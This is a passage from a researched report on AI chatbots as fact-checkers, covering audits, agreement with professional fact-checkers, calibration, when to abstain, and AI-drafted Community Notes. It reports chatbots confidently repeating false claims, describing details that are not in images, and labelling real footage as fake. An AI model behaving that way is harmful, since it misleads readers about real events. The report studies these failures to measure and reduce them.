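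Google disagreed with the method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The questions probably are rare, but people who have just seen a planted story are the ones who would ask why Ukraine bombed the monastery, so leading questions seem to me a fair test of that situation.

But each chatbot got only 30 questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and more in practice because the questions come in pairs about the same 15 stories. Some of the stories were also months old by July, so other people had had time to rebut them. The test is therefore better evidence about planted stories in general than about the first hours of a story, when the planted pages may be all there is. Morgan Wack, one of the researchers behind the study of Grok requests on X, told NPR about a working paper in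 which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

### Why NewsGuard's earlier audits look worse

NewsGuard's own audits have found much worse performance. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). The chatbots' behavior also changed in a way that this figure doesn't show.

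| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit became more likely both to spread falsehoods and to debunk them, because they stopped declining to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had changed them to respond to more prompts and given them access to the web. Whether that was progress depends on how one scores a refusal. NewsGuard counts it as a failure, which is fair for the claims it uses, since it can prove all of them false. But declining would be the right answer to a claim that nobody can yet check, so a chatbot trained to do well on this audit could do badly on such claims.

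Chatbots answered more prompts, and the share of their answers containing false information also rose, from about 26% to 35%. They may have been taking on harder questions or finding worse sources on the web. The most widely repeated falsehood in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the war with Israel. Stories like this spread while reliable reporters are still trying to confirm what happened.

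The fall from 35% in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit to about 25% in NPR's test may partly reflect improvement, but the designs are too different to tell. NPR tested the six most popular chatbots in the United States, while NewsGuard's ten included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. NPR's stories all came from foreign states. NewsGuard's regular audits also include prompts from a user who wants help spreading the falsehood. A chatbot that writes a persuasive fake article on request has done something harmful, but it hasn't necessarily misjudged whether the story is true. NPR's 25% also includes muddled answers, some of which were partly right.

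Results also depend heavily on which models and claims a tester picks. In August 2026, Mediaweek (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots had failed to debunk ten pro-China claims 53% of the time in a NewsGuard audit. Results can also vary by language, and NPR asked all its questions in English. In a test by the newspaper Les Echos, described by Euronews (2025), Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English but 31% in French.

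### Pictures and video

Of the 33 errors that Full Fact listed before publication, 27 were about images or video. About half of those involved generated or edited pictures, and most of the rest involved real footage from another place or time. Generated material is a growing part of the charity's work and makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

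News reports can establish that a strike happened without showing whether a particular photograph is of that strike. In June 2025, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. DFRLab found that Grok sometimes cited accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to support its view that the footage was real. Iranian attacks had taken place, which made the video plausible, and Grok treated this as proof. Better search would not have helped much, because each additional report of the attacks made the fake seem more likely to be real.

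The same thing could easily happen with the invented strike. If the post about 40 civilians came with a photo from a different war, the accurate answer would be that the strike happened but the photo shows something else. A single "true" or "false" would mislead people about either the strike or the photo.

Finding a picture's origin is often the only way to settle a dispute about it. Recycled footage usually has an older copy somewhere online. A newly generated image has no earlier copy, but neither does a genuine photo taken an hour ago, so a failed search doesn't show whether an image is real. The model must then rely on the image's visible content, and it can report details that aren't there. Grok reported the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" in the airport video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

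AI summaries of image searches have also been wrong. In August 2025, Full Fact ran screenshots from misleading videos through Google Lens, an image search tool, and found that its AI summaries gave false or misleading information about several of the videos, including some supposedly from Gaza, Ukraine and the Air India crash.

Greater suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because models also reject real footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled a real but wrongly captioned video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published the video's true origin. If a model made that mistake about genuine video of a strike, it would be presenting evidence of an attack as fake, which is often what the attacker wants people to believe.

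## How closely do model verdicts match those of fact-checkers?

On X in 2025, the Grok and Perplexity bots agreed with professional fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand had professionals rate 100 of the posts the bots had fact-checked, and measured both rates of agreement against individual fact-checkers rather than a majority.

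| Judges compared | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Two fact-checkers | 64.0% |
| Perplexity bot and a fact-checker | 57.7% |
| Grok bot and a fact-checker | 54.5% |

The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its paid interface for software developers. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, at a rate not significantly different from 64.0%.

This is close to the fair comparison that most studies lack. The bots and the people judged the same posts, which were chosen by members of the public who wanted them checked rather than by a newsroom. The verdict scale had at least one option between "true" and "false", since the researchers separately count cases where one verdict was "true" and the other "false" as strong disagreement.

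Raw agreement understates the gap because some matches happen by chance. If there were three labels and each judge used them equally often, two judges would match by chance on a third of posts. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be 0.46 between fact-checkers, 0.37 for Perplexity and 0.32 for the Grok bot. With a more uneven mix of labels, all three values would be lower.

### How much 100 posts can show

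With one rating per post, a score of 54.5% on 100 posts has a margin of error of about ten points. Three fact-checkers per post would give 300 comparisons, which would cut the margin to under six points if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because when all three fact-checkers agree, a bot that disagrees with one disagrees with all three. If the fact-checkers split the way Allen and colleagues' freelancers did, with all three agreeing on about half of the items and two of the three on most of the rest, the margin is roughly eight points for a bot and seven for the fact-checkers themselves.

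On the same assumptions, the margin of error on the gap between bot and human is eight or nine points. The Grok bot's gap of 9.5 points is therefore just large enough to distinguish from chance, but Perplexity's gap of 6.3 points is not. The researchers report that both bots are significantly below the human rate. A different test or a different pattern of splits might justify that, but the evidence is weaker for Perplexity than for Grok.

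The developer versions could still be worse than fact-checkers, because their result has a margin of error of eight points. A version of Grok that matched fact-checkers on 57% of posts would also "not differ significantly" from 64%. With fewer posts the margin would be wider, and with only ten almost any model would pass. To show that a model is as good as a fact-checker, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and then show that the whole margin of error falls within it. If that limit were five points, a model that equalled fact-checkers would have to be tested on about 600 posts to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

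Wack and Warren cite a later, larger version of the study from September 2026, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap is now only 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about six, so Grok-3's agreement rate could be about seven points lower than the fact-checkers' or nearly five points higher.

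Part of the change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. If the 188 posts include the original 100, the fact-checkers agreed on only about 54% of the new ones. More disagreement among people doesn't make a model better, so anyone who quotes a model's score from this study should also quote the human score from the same version.

These figures suggest that in 2025, Grok's verdicts matched those of a professional fact-checker working alone about as closely as another professional's did, or somewhat less closely. They don't show how Grok compares with a newsroom's finished fact-checks. Some of Grok's agreement may also come from relying on published fact-checks. ASL19 collected a year of replies in which Grok mentioned the fact-checking organisation Factnameh, and in some of them Grok had cited professional fact-checks to reach an accurate answer.

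An average over many posts also doesn't show how a bot does on the newest ones. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single fast-moving story. Mantzarlis's examples include Grok confidently spreading false information about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran.

Grok-3 is an old model, and newer systems may be far ahead of it. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes running a fact-checking agent overnight on 82 new photos from X, and calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". Caulfield built the agent, and many of the checks drew on older fact-checks, so the results are a reason to repeat the Grok-3 comparison with newer models but can't replace it. Nobody seems to have published a kappa for agreement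 between late-2026 models and several fact-checkers rating the same new claims.

### Why the public bot did worse

The bot and the developer versions may differ because they answered at different times. Wack and Warren report that in early 2026, Grok's public replies came a median of 59 seconds after the request. Renault, Mosleh and Rand could only test the developer versions on these posts after the bot had answered. If those versions could search the web, they had access to later reporting and perhaps a published fact-check. In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots gave corrected answers once an article was online.

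Another possible cause is the step that turns the bot's prose into a label. A developer can tell a model to answer with one word from a list, but the public bot writes a short paragraph that someone has to classify. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed or declined. The two agreed on 84% (a kappa of 0.76), and each agreed with the model that did the rest of the sorting on only 74%. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply was firm or mixed. When two sorters both labelled a reply true or false, they chose the same label at least 96% of the time.

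Sorting errors of this size could produce most of the gap. Suppose the bot's true match rate with fact-checkers was 64%, but the sorting gave 15% of its replies the wrong label. Most of the matches among those replies would be lost and only a few new ones would appear by chance, so the measured rate would fall to about 57%.

The bot may also be a different product. The developer chooses the model version and writes the instructions, whereas the public bot has a humorous persona and its replies have to fit into a conversation. Bobek and colleagues describe the persona as deliberate. The bot also gives inconsistent answers, as the people who asked it about the Tel Aviv airport video found.

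A live test could separate these causes. Whenever someone tags Grok, researchers could immediately send the same post to the developer version, once with the user's wording and once with a list of labels, and repeat both a month later. A gap that appeared only after a month would suggest that hindsight was the cause. Until someone does this, the bot's score is the better guide to what people on X were getting, while the developer score shows at best what the model could do.

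### How often models agree with each other

Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. They differed more mildly on the remaining third. If we exclude that third, the bots contradicted each other on at least one post in five, and the share would be higher if we also excluded any matches on a middle label.

Wack and Warren found almost the same rate a year later with a different method. They gave Perplexity's search model, Sonar, a sample of posts from January and February 2026 on which Grok had given a verdict. Sonar reached a conclusion on 355 of the posts that Grok had called true or false, and contradicted Grok on about 18% of them. Sonar also rated as accurate 100 of the 167 claims on which Grok's answer had been mixed.

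Opposite verdicts can't both be right, so at least one model was wrong each time this happened.

In July 2026, Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* compared newer models with each other on a larger scale: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, and its users had submitted the 1,000 claims since May. Each model chose one of five labels, from "true" to "false". The table shows how far apart the two most distant verdicts were on the 997 claims that all five models answered.

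| Largest gap among the five models | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step | 40% |
| Two steps | 12% |
| Three steps | 8% |
| "True" against "false" | 3% |

Lenz's headline figure is that the models failed to agree on 63% of claims, but on most of those the widest gap was a single step, such as "true" against "mostly true". The average pair of models chose the same label 63% of the time, which is about how often fact-checkers do on scales of four or five labels. Unweighted kappa works out at roughly 0.47, the same as Lim found between PolitiFact and the Washington Post. (Lenz reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, which is higher because it gives credit for near misses.)

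Much of the disagreement came from how the models used the scale. Gemini and Sonar agreed least often, on 49% of claims. Gemini chose one of the three middle labels 16% of the time, while Sonar did so 56% of the time. Two newsrooms that differed this much in their use of labels would disagree just as often, even if they agreed on most of the facts.

That similarity doesn't show that the models are as accurate as fact-checkers, because no person rated these claims. Lenz had also rewritten each claim to remove emotional and ambiguous wording, one of the main reasons careful people disagree. The models also could not decline to answer. Fable 5 gave no usable answer on 145 claims, and Lenz filled nearly all of the gaps with verdicts from another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

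### Taking a vote

When models often disagree, how much it helps to ask several and follow the majority depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each judge 75% of true-or-false claims correctly. In one case, their mistakes are independent. In the other, all three misjudge the same 15% of claims, perhaps because the only early reports are wrong, and the rest of their mistakes are independent.

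| | Independent mistakes | Some claims fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 75% | 75% |
| The majority is right | 84% | 82% |
| All three agree | 44% | 74% |
| All three are wrong, when they agree | 4% | 21% |

The vote helps in both cases. The shared mistakes hardly reduce its accuracy, but they make unanimity far less informative. When three models agree, a user might reasonably expect the answer to be almost certainly right, but in the second case it would be wrong one time in five.

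Models share mistakes, at least on exam questions. In one striking case, Kim and colleagues found that an older Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. Where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparison results could be due to chance.

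The two bots on X agreed with each other on 52.6% of posts, slightly less often than either agreed with a fact-checker. If they had shared most of their mistakes, they should have agreed with each other more. The comparison is weak evidence because it uses two different sets of posts, but it suggests that in 2025 each bot made many errors that the other did not. Taking a vote among models could remove errors of this kind.

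But a vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model, as it was on the questions about Colombian law. So it matters which model is best on news, and Lenz's data can't show this. Fable 5 matched the majority of the other models most often (86%), but the majority could have been wrong. If fact-checkers rated a few hundred of Lenz's claims, researchers could measure how often the models are wrong when they all agree.

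### Community Notes as a yardstick

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also compared the bots with Community Notes. A note that flags a post on X as misleading appears under the post only if enough users rate the note helpful, including people who usually disagree politically. In the first version of the study, the bots judged 21% to 28% of the posts deemed misleading to be true, according to Glauser (2026) in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

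In a rough update based on Wack and Warren's figures, Grok had called about 19% of posts true, counting only posts from early 2026 that carried a note and on which it gave a firm verdict. The update isn't strictly comparable with the earlier result because it leaves out mixed verdicts.

Not all of these are mistakes, because a note's writer may accept the post's main claim but object to how the post presents it. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts Grok had called true were about framing, context, outdated information or side details. Excluding those would lower the 19% to about 12%. Raters were also more divided over notes on posts Grok had called true, marking them helpful 47.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% for notes on posts it had called false.

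The comparison is stronger because Grok could rarely have taken its verdict from the note. Only 5.7% of the displayed notes were visible before somebody first asked Grok about the post, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours afterwards. Grok therefore had less evidence than the people who later wrote and rated the note.

X never displays Community Notes written to confirm that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and none appeared. Comparing a bot's verdicts with the displayed notes can therefore show whether it accepts false claims but not whether it rejects true ones, so a bot that called every post on X false would agree with the notes perfectly.

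There may also be fewer human verdicts to check Grok against if people turn to it instead of writing Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used the earlier trend to estimate how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than estimated.

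### Are the verdicts even-handed?

Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. In earlier studies, ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people showed the same pattern. It has at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

The simplest explanation for the lower ratings of Republican posts is that those posts really were less accurate. The agreement among two rival companies' bots, professional fact-checkers and crowds supports this, especially as people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. But these judgments may not be independent, because the bots learned from much of the same text and can find and cite the fact-checkers' own articles.

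A second possibility is that the posts people ask the bots about are unrepresentative. Users from both parties were more likely to question Republicans' posts, so the pattern doesn't come only from Democrats challenging their opponents. But if one side's most outlandish posts spread further, more people will ask about them, and the bots' verdicts will be weak evidence about that side's ordinary posts.

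The third explanation is bias in the models or their sources. *IssueBench* (2025), a test of models as writing assistants, compared their positions on 20 political issues with those of American voters. Every model was closer to Democratic voters on all but three issues. But favouring same-sex marriage is different from misjudging whether a senator quoted a statistic correctly, and the study could not determine what caused the lean. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by search models also lean left.

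Signs of bias in one step of a system can be hard to interpret. For *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write passages for and against various claims, and it refused one task far more often than the other. It refused, for example, to write in support of a rumour that leaked documents showed the Trump administration attacking the singer Billie Eilish. A refusal like that could protect a Republican administration from a false story, so a count of refusals doesn't show which party they help.

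Overall rates can't show whether a bot calls more Republican posts false because more of them are false or because it is harsher on Republicans. If 40% of Republican posts and 30% of Democratic posts are false, a bot that correctly judges 80% of true posts and 80% of false posts from either party will call 44% of the Republican posts and 38% of the Democratic posts false. But a bot that is harsher on Republicans could produce the same rates if 35% of each party's posts were false.

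To tell whether the bot is biased, researchers would need to know how often it calls each party's true posts false and false posts true. Bias against Republicans would show up as true Republican posts that the bot called false and false Democratic posts that it called true. The correct verdicts should come from later records where possible, such as official counts or full transcripts. Drawing posts at random from each party's accounts would remove the effect of who asks the bot to check them.

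Researchers could look for the source of any bias with two further experiments. They could give a model the same sentence twice, attributed once to a Republican and once to a Democrat. If the verdict changed although the evidence was the same, the model would be reacting to the speaker. Researchers could also keep the model fixed and change which outlets it can search, to see whether the bias comes from its sources. Agreement between fact-checkers, crowds and bots makes it likely that real differences in accuracy explain part of the pattern, but no test described here shows how much.

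### Questions with the rules fixed in advance

Models do much better when people have already settled what a question means. Forecasting sites and betting markets post questions such as whether a bill will pass by a certain date, and someone must later decide whether the answer was yes or no. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had models decide the answers to 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, on subjects including court cases, hurricanes and diplomacy over Gaza.

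In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. An experienced forecaster then checked 100 random questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes each, and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Answering "no" every time would have been wrong on about 29% of the questions.

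An accuracy of about 95% is far higher than any result in the comparisons with fact-checkers, but the task was much easier. Each question had a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, and the agents searched at least two weeks after the deadline. Models had also screened the questions and kept only those they rated "great" for clarity and "very certainly" possible for an agent to settle. This removed the kind of claim that fact-checkers argue about. After the models also removed duplicates, about one in nine of the original 14,073 questions remained.

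Even with written rules, the agents had trouble recognising that a question had no valid answer. Of the four remaining errors, two were plain mistakes. In the other two, the agents answered yes or no when the question should have been cancelled because the required source had no data. Three of the 100 questions should have been cancelled, and the system caught one. The Gemini agents on their own would not have cancelled any of the 1,499. Bosse and colleagues noticed that these agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

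Someone could turn part of the claim about yesterday's strike into a question of this kind, such as "By 1 July, will Airwars have identified at least 40 dead civilians by name?" A model could probably settle that in July by opening one page. But people would first have to agree to trust Airwars, count only named victims, and wait until July. The morning after the strike, the two sides would mostly be arguing about those choices, and a person who asks "@grok is this true?" hasn't made any of them.

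## When should a model withhold its verdict and hand the claim to people?

A model should hand a claim to people when it is more likely to be wrong than they are, by enough to justify the time they would spend on it. To apply this rule, whoever runs the model has to know how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular claim and have people available who could do better.

### Answering only when confident

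In selective answering, a model gives each verdict a confidence score, and the operator publishes only verdicts that score above some threshold. The model abstains on the remaining claims, either giving no verdict or saying the evidence is insufficient. In this invented example, a model judges 100 claims. In each row, the last two columns show the result if the operator publishes every verdict in that row and the rows above it.

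| Model's confidence | Claims | Wrong verdicts | Share of claims answered | Error rate on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 85% to 94% | 20 | 2 | 60% | 7% |
| 70% to 84% | 20 | 5 | 80% | 11% |
| Below 70% | 20 | 10 | 100% | 19% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it shows how much accuracy improves when the model answers fewer claims. An ordinary accuracy score, here 81%, describes only the end of that curve where the model answers every claim. If the 19 mistakes were spread evenly over the four rows, the error rate would be 19% at every threshold, and abstaining would not improve accuracy.

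A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model can have a low error and still give no help in deciding which verdicts to withhold. If it got 81 of 100 claims right and reported 81% confidence on every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to find the 19 wrong verdicts.

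### What can serve as confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (January 2026) found that the confidence models state is systematically too high, and proposed replacing it with two other measurements.

The first, certainty, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words when it gives its verdict. If words meaning "true" have a total probability of 0.9 and words meaning "false" have 0.1, the certainty is the difference, 0.8. The second, consistency, measures whether the model's explanations agree when it is given opposite assumptions. The model generates several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false, and another program estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other. If the claim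 is that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that has learned the right answer will give Canberra in both sets, so its consistency will be high.

Combining the two scores reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points on a set of scientific claims, and GPT-4o mini's from 39.4 to 20.8 on claims that require several facts from Wikipedia. An average error of 13 or 21 points is still too large for a decision that may depend on five points. The certainty score also reaches its maximum whenever the two most likely words mean the same thing, such as "True" and "true", even if the overall split between true and false is only 58% to 42%.

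Wang and colleagues use the scores to decide how much to search and never send a claim to a person. When both scores are high, the system answers from memory, which saves effort on old claims but is dangerous on new ones. The version of ChatGPT that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture would probably have scored high on both measures. Any claim that might depend on events after the training cutoff should therefore trigger a search, regardless of confidence.

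Agreement across repeated runs is another possible signal, and it is easy to obtain. A verdict that changes when the model sees the same evidence again is worth checking. But a model can also repeatedly give the same wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 and Claude models did on science questions. Agreement among sources is useful only if someone has traced the reports and found that they originated independently.

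### How often models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model doesn't get right and reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In autumn 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. About a year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the older figure may not be strictly comparable, but the change is large enough to suggest that developers can train models to abstain.

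The company calls this figure the hallucination rate, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 10, while another gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong, and declines 30. Both have a hallucination rate of 50%, but 11% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 43% of the second's.

The quiz tests recall of settled facts, so it can't show whether Gemini 4 Argon would also abstain on a disputed death toll. A model that abstains when it can't recall a date can still fail to detect a conflict between two sources.

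### A rule for handing over

Let L be the cost of publishing a wrong verdict and r the cost of having a person review the claim. Let m be the chance that the model is wrong and h the chance that the reviewer is. Publishing the model's verdict has an expected cost of mL. Sending the claim to the reviewer costs r for the work, plus an expected hL for the reviewer's mistakes. Handing over is therefore cheaper when mL is greater than r + hL, which can be rearranged as:

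(m − h)L > r

Suppose a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 5, and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. If m is the model's probability of being wrong, the operator should hand over a claim when (m − 0.10) × 100 is greater than 5, which means when m is above 0.15. The model should publish its own verdict only if it is at least 85% likely to be right. The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and doesn't penalise declining, so a model improves its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model tuned for that test would answer claims on which it is between 50% and 85% likely to be right, all of which should go to reviewers under this rule.

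In the invented example, the model's error rates in the four confidence groups are 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The rule sends the two least confident groups, 40 claims in total, to people. The total cost is then 1,000, compared with 1,900 if the model answers everything and 1,500 if people answer everything.

The threshold should apply to the chance of error on each claim, not to the average across all the claims the model answers. If the model answers the top three groups, its average error rate is 11%, which is below the 15% threshold. But one verdict in four is wrong in the third group, and answering that group raises the total loss to 1,200.

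The reviewer's error rate also depends on the claim. If each article had one correct label, the freelancers in Allen and colleagues' study were right at most about 80% of the time on average. With h, the reviewer's error rate, at 0.20, the threshold rises to 0.25. In the first hour after a strike, a reviewer who can read only the same few web pages may be no more accurate than the model, in which case handing over the claim gains nothing. Both should then abstain, since the right answer to most LiveFact claims was "ambiguous" three days before the headline. A reviewer is worth waiting for if they can do something the model can't, such as phone the hospital.

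The threshold also falls as mistakes become more serious. If a wrong verdict on who bombed a school is assigned a loss of 1,000 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold drops from 0.15 to 0.105.

### When reviewers are slow or scarce

People usually take longer than a model, and this delay counts against handing them a claim. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of correction notes on X, found that notes that reached a decision took a median of about six hours to do so. If each hour without an answer counts as a loss of 2, a six-hour wait adds 12 to the loss from review. The threshold for handing over a claim rises from 0.15 to 0.27, so the model should now answer the claims in the third group itself.

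But delay can also make the reviewer more accurate. An investigator who waits for a list of the dead may go from being wrong half the time to one time in 20. For a claim about a strike, it can make sense to report the conflicting counts immediately and delay the verdict.

When there are too few reviewers to check every claim, they should start with the claims where review would prevent the most harm, which are not always the ones the model is least sure about. Suppose h is 0.10. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a claim wrong and the error would do 100 units of harm, review prevents an expected 40 units. If the chance is only 20% but the error would do 1,000 units of harm, review prevents an expected 100. Sorting the queue by confidence alone would wrongly put the first claim ahead of the second.

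### What wrong and unsure verdicts do to readers

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether people believe it, and experiments suggest that they do. In an early experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5, which had no search, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true, four false and 13 uncertain.

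Seeing ChatGPT's answers did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people improved it by 18 percentage points. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in false headlines for which ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer rose by 9.12 points, though that result is based on only two headlines.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers still follow their wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026), accepted by a 2027 conference on social media research, reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search. The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment's result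 before the second's.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, it reduced trust in the headline by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Wrongly endorsing a false headline had a smaller effect. If that holds more widely, models may do more damage by habitually doubting surprising news than by occasionally accepting false claims. But the researchers did not choose at random which headlines the chatbots got wrong, and those headlines may have differed in other ways.

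The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the experiment, the chatbot and whether the headline was true. They would probably do worse on breaking news, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots had instructions to cite where possible.

Abstaining can also change what readers believe. The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, even in some true headlines, while ChatGPT's uncertainty in the 2024 experiment raised belief in false ones. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which readers could take as mild support, whereas "unverifiable" sounds like a warning. A model that abstains should therefore say what it looked for and what is missing, so that readers don't mistake a lack of evidence for evidence for or against the claim.

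It may also matter which model gives the verdict. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans in *@Grok Is This True?*, verdicts from language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, but this did not happen with Perplexity. In the July 2026 experiments, a chatbot's political slant made little difference, perhaps because those chatbots didn't have famous names.

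### Models draft, people decide

X has the largest working example of a system that divides fact-checking between models and people. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose Community Notes, but human raters still decide which notes appear.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* tested one such program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The program proposed 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13.07% of the program's notes and 18.02% of the human-written notes.

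That comparison was unfair to the program, which received a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one had usually come first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the program's had 22, and X's formula keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the program's notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18). A larger share of them would also have been displayed (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could be due to chance.

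The program also answered selectively. It declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and on 6.9% because it found too little evidence. Even so, it wrote too many notes. Raters who criticised a note called it unnecessary 36.6% of the time when the program had written it and 25.7% when a person had. The program often took jokes and opinions literally. This is a mistake in choosing what to check, the first step of fact-checking, and better evidence wouldn't prevent it.

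X's own program is much more selective. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program handled the widest selection of posts available to it in June 2026.

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts received | 682,889 |
| A model expects that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| The program drafts a note | 76,787 |
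| Automatic filters let a note through | 8,981 |
| Human raters approve a note | 946 |

After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and can withdraw it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. These steps save raters' time. In June, the program wrote 52% of the notes X displayed while using only 22% of all ratings.

However, most of these filters predict whether raters will like a note, not whether it is true. Approval can be a good guide to accuracy: an earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. But if most raters believe the same wrong early report, the system will learn to repeat it.

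Letting people decide also doesn't stop every mistake from spreading. In October 2025, a bot drafted a note that wrongly dated MSNBC's new video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. The bot later corrected itself. In other cases raters did stop bad drafts, including one from a bot that seemed to lack the information that Donald Trump was president again.

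### Too few raters

Most notes don't get a decision. R Street Institute found that of the 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still needed more ratings. Some of these had plenty of ratings but support from only one political side.

Among notes that got a decision, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street Institute estimates that thousands more AI notes would succeed if people rated them. The estimate assumes that unrated notes are as good as rated ones, which is probably too optimistic because clear notes on popular posts are likely to attract ratings first.

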